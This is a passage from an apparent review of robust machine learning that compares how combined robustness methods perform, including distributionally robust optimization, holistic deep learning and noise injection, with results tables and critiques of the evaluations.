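For the preference test, Hanselle and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and tested it on the harmlessness part. Ordinary training had an error of 49.0%, barely better than guessing. When they chose the settings on half of the harmlessness data and tested on the other half, the best single method had an error of 38.6% and the best combination 32.1%. When they chose the settings using only helpfulness data, the selected combination had an error of 47.4%, although vicinal training alone would have had 38.8%.

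The 32.1% depends on having about 21,000 labelled pairs from the harmlessness data for validation. The training set had only about 30,000 pairs, so training on those labelled pairs would probably help more than using them for validation.

The comparison between combinations and single methods is also somewhat uneven. Every combination had the same number of settings to try, but the search on images covered 32 sets of methods, compared with six when it allowed at most one method. Having more candidates makes it more likely that a good one is found in validation. This can't explain the whole gain, because in five repetitions with fixed settings, all five methods together averaged 16.2%, compared with 20.0% for Wasserstein DRO.

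The main image experiments used clean labels, so they provide little evidence about wrong ones. Label smoothing must have helped in those experiments for another reason. In a pilot study with 25% wrong labels, Mixup's advantage over ordinary training grew from 1.8 points after 60 passes through the data to 7.2 after 180. When validation data determined the length of each run, the advantage was only 1.9 points. Most of the 7.2-point advantage therefore came from ordinary training continuing past its best point. The same may be true of other comparisons with a fixed training length.

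### Finite samples, measurement noise and corrupted data

In *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, Bennouna and Van Parys (2022) classify errors into three types by how they affect the data, rather than by whether they affect inputs, labels or the model. Statistical error arises because the sample is finite. Noise can affect every measurement, but only by a limited amount. The third type, which they call misspecification, is a small share of examples that may be completely wrong. In the first section, this term referred to the model class, but here it refers to the data.

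A blurred scan would usually count as noise, and a reversed diagnosis as a corrupted example. More data reduces statistical error but does not remove noise or corruption.

Bennouna and Van Parys argue that each of the usual ambiguity sets protects efficiently against only one source of uncertainty. A KL set works well for statistical error but fails under even slight noise, because the KL divergence between a distribution and a slightly shifted copy of it can be infinite. A Wasserstein set handles noise well but may have to be very large to cover statistical error.

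The method allows every example to move a limited distance and a share $\alpha$ of examples to change completely. In the worst case, the opponent replaces the examples that have the lowest losses with ones that have the highest possible loss. Suppose five examples have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.5 after the worst small changes, and the highest possible loss is 3. If one in five may be corrupted, the opponent replaces the example with a loss of 0.1, and the average rises from 0.6 to 1.18. Similarly, the worst label flips against a fixed boundary are those that raise the loss most. A KL set around the altered data then covers statistical error.

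Bennouna and Van Parys prove that, if the noise and corruption stay within their limits, the true expected loss exceeds this worst-case loss with a probability of at most

$$e^{-rn+c}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $r$ the size of the KL set. They also prove that any other method with the same guarantee must be at least as pessimistic. The constant $c$ does not depend on the number of weights, which is unusual and useful for large networks. However, it does depend on how many small balls it takes to cover the space of possible data. For colour photographs this number is probably so large that the guarantee means little at ordinary sample sizes.

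*Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) applies the method to deep networks. Training attacks each image with PGD and then reweights the attacked images in the batch, which takes less than 6% longer than adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, protection against statistical error raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 46.1% to 50.4%. But at their best points during training, adversarial training reached 53.2% and the new method reached 52.2%. As with adversarial weight perturbation, much of the benefit at the end of training comes from preventing robust overfitting, and here stopping adversarial training early would have worked better.

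They attribute the overfitting partly to a change of adversary. The attacks used in training target a model fitted to one particular sample, and the model adapts to them. Different training data would have produced different attacks. They prove that this dependence on the sample adds to the usual gap between training and test loss, under an assumption that holds for convex losses but not necessarily for neural networks.

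The method also lowered the test loss when up to 25% of the training labels were randomly wrong. This is surprising because the method gives extra weight to the highest loss in each batch, which often belongs to a mislabelled image. The improvement may come partly from less confident predictions, since the test loss heavily penalises confident mistakes.

### The model stays fixed

Both approaches describe uncertainty about data. Hanselle and colleagues say they take the model class and the loss as given, so a method like rSDNet, which changes only the loss, falls outside their stages. Altered weights also fall outside them, because the ambiguity set contains distributions of inputs and labels. A network trained through all four stages could therefore still fail on a device that rounds its weights.

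One proposal is to use validation to choose the model class along with the other settings. This would help a developer choose between, say, a linear model and a neural network. It would not protect the chosen model against faulty memory or reveal when several equally accurate models make different predictions for the same patient.

A wider combination is mathematically possible. Adversarial weight perturbation already nests changes to images inside changes to weights, and a similar step could follow the four stages. Hanselle and colleagues did not test such a combination, so it is unknown whether the gains would be cumulative.

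### Robust, stable and sparse networks

In *Holistic Deep Learning*, Bertsimas, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues (2021) come closer to model uncertainty by asking how much a network depends on the particular sample used to train it. Their loss function has three parts.

To make the network robust to input changes, the procedure approximates it by a linear function near each example. Training against the worst input change then adds a penalty on the gradient with respect to the input, much as it added a penalty on the weights of the linear classifier in the first section.

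For stability, the training procedure minimises the average loss on the worst subset of a chosen size, meaning the examples with the highest losses. If three examples have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2 and the subset size is two, it minimises the average of 0.5 and 2, which is 1.25. CreDRO uses the same rule to train its ensembles. For sparsity, the procedure adds a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero, so the network needs less memory.

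The table shows results for four of the eight versions tested. Attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. "Worst split" is the lowest accuracy among ten networks trained on different parts of the data.

| | Ordinary | Robust | Robust and stable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean accuracy | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| MNIST, robust accuracy | 49.6% | 78.4% | 79.5% | 76.0% |
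| MNIST, worst split | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, weights at zero | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.8% | 69.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 26.7% | 27.1% | 29.1% | 30.6% |
| CIFAR-10, worst split | 69.7% | 69.7% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10, weights at zero | 0% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

Adding sparsity lowered robust accuracy by 3.5 points on MNIST but raised it by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figures are low for such a mild attack, which allowed about a third of the usual change per pixel. The networks were also weak by current standards, with a clean accuracy of about 70%. Training with all three parts combined took 16 times as long on average, mainly because sparsity required five rounds of training. Without sparsity, it took 2.7 times as long.

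The stability results show little benefit on images, where the least accurate of the ten ordinary networks was already within half a point of the average. Lockfisch and colleagues showed that networks with similar accuracy can still disagree on individual images, and Bertsimas and colleagues did not measure agreement among the ten.

They also did not test the networks with altered weights. Sparsity could make errors in the weights more harmful, because it is the opposite of redundancy, which Stutz and colleagues gave as the reason clipping helps.

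Bertsimas and colleagues also tried to predict which version suits a new dataset. They fitted decision trees to results from 40 tabular datasets, using features such as the number of classes and the accuracy of an ordinary network. On five further datasets, the recommended version beat ordinary training on every objective they considered. Five datasets are a small test, but if the result holds more widely, developers could skip much of the search that Hanselle and colleagues did.

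### Noise in every part of the network

*Navigating Noise* (Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) tested random changes to inputs, labels, activations, weights and gradients. These included methods already described, such as Mixup, label smoothing and Gaussian noise on the weights. Each change had a strength and a probability of being applied to a given batch, so tuning these could switch off a harmful change.

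The most useful type of noise depended on the task. Random cropping and flipping worked best for image classification, along with AugMix, which applies a series of image-processing operations. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero, worked well for text, as did Gaussian noise on the weights for predicting numbers from tabular data.

Ferianc and colleagues then combined the two or three best types of noise for each task. They either kept the settings found for each type separately or tuned the combination with the same 50 trials allowed for a single type. The table shows how many places each approach gained over training without noise in a ranking of all methods, averaged over tasks and measures.

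| Test data | Two types, separate settings | Three types, separate settings | Two types, tuned together | Three types, tuned together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training data | 4.75 | 3.69 | 4.34 | 3.30 |
| Altered | 5.24 | 4.43 | 5.00 | 2.59 |

Combining two types worked better than combining three. This may be partly because the tuning budget was small and three types have more settings to search. The separate settings also had an advantage, because each came from its own 50 trials. Combinations helped most in classification, while a single type was often enough for predicting numbers. Ranks do not show how large the improvements were.

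The methods in the best pair sometimes act on the same part of the network. In the best pair for images, both methods change the input, while the best pair for predicting numbers from tables adds noise to the weights and the activations. A combination can therefore be useful without covering every possible source of error.

Ferianc and colleagues chose these changes to improve accuracy and calibration, not to imitate real faults. They explicitly excluded labels that were already wrong, and their tests altered only the inputs. Weight noise improved some results, but they did not test whether it helps a network whose weights change after training.
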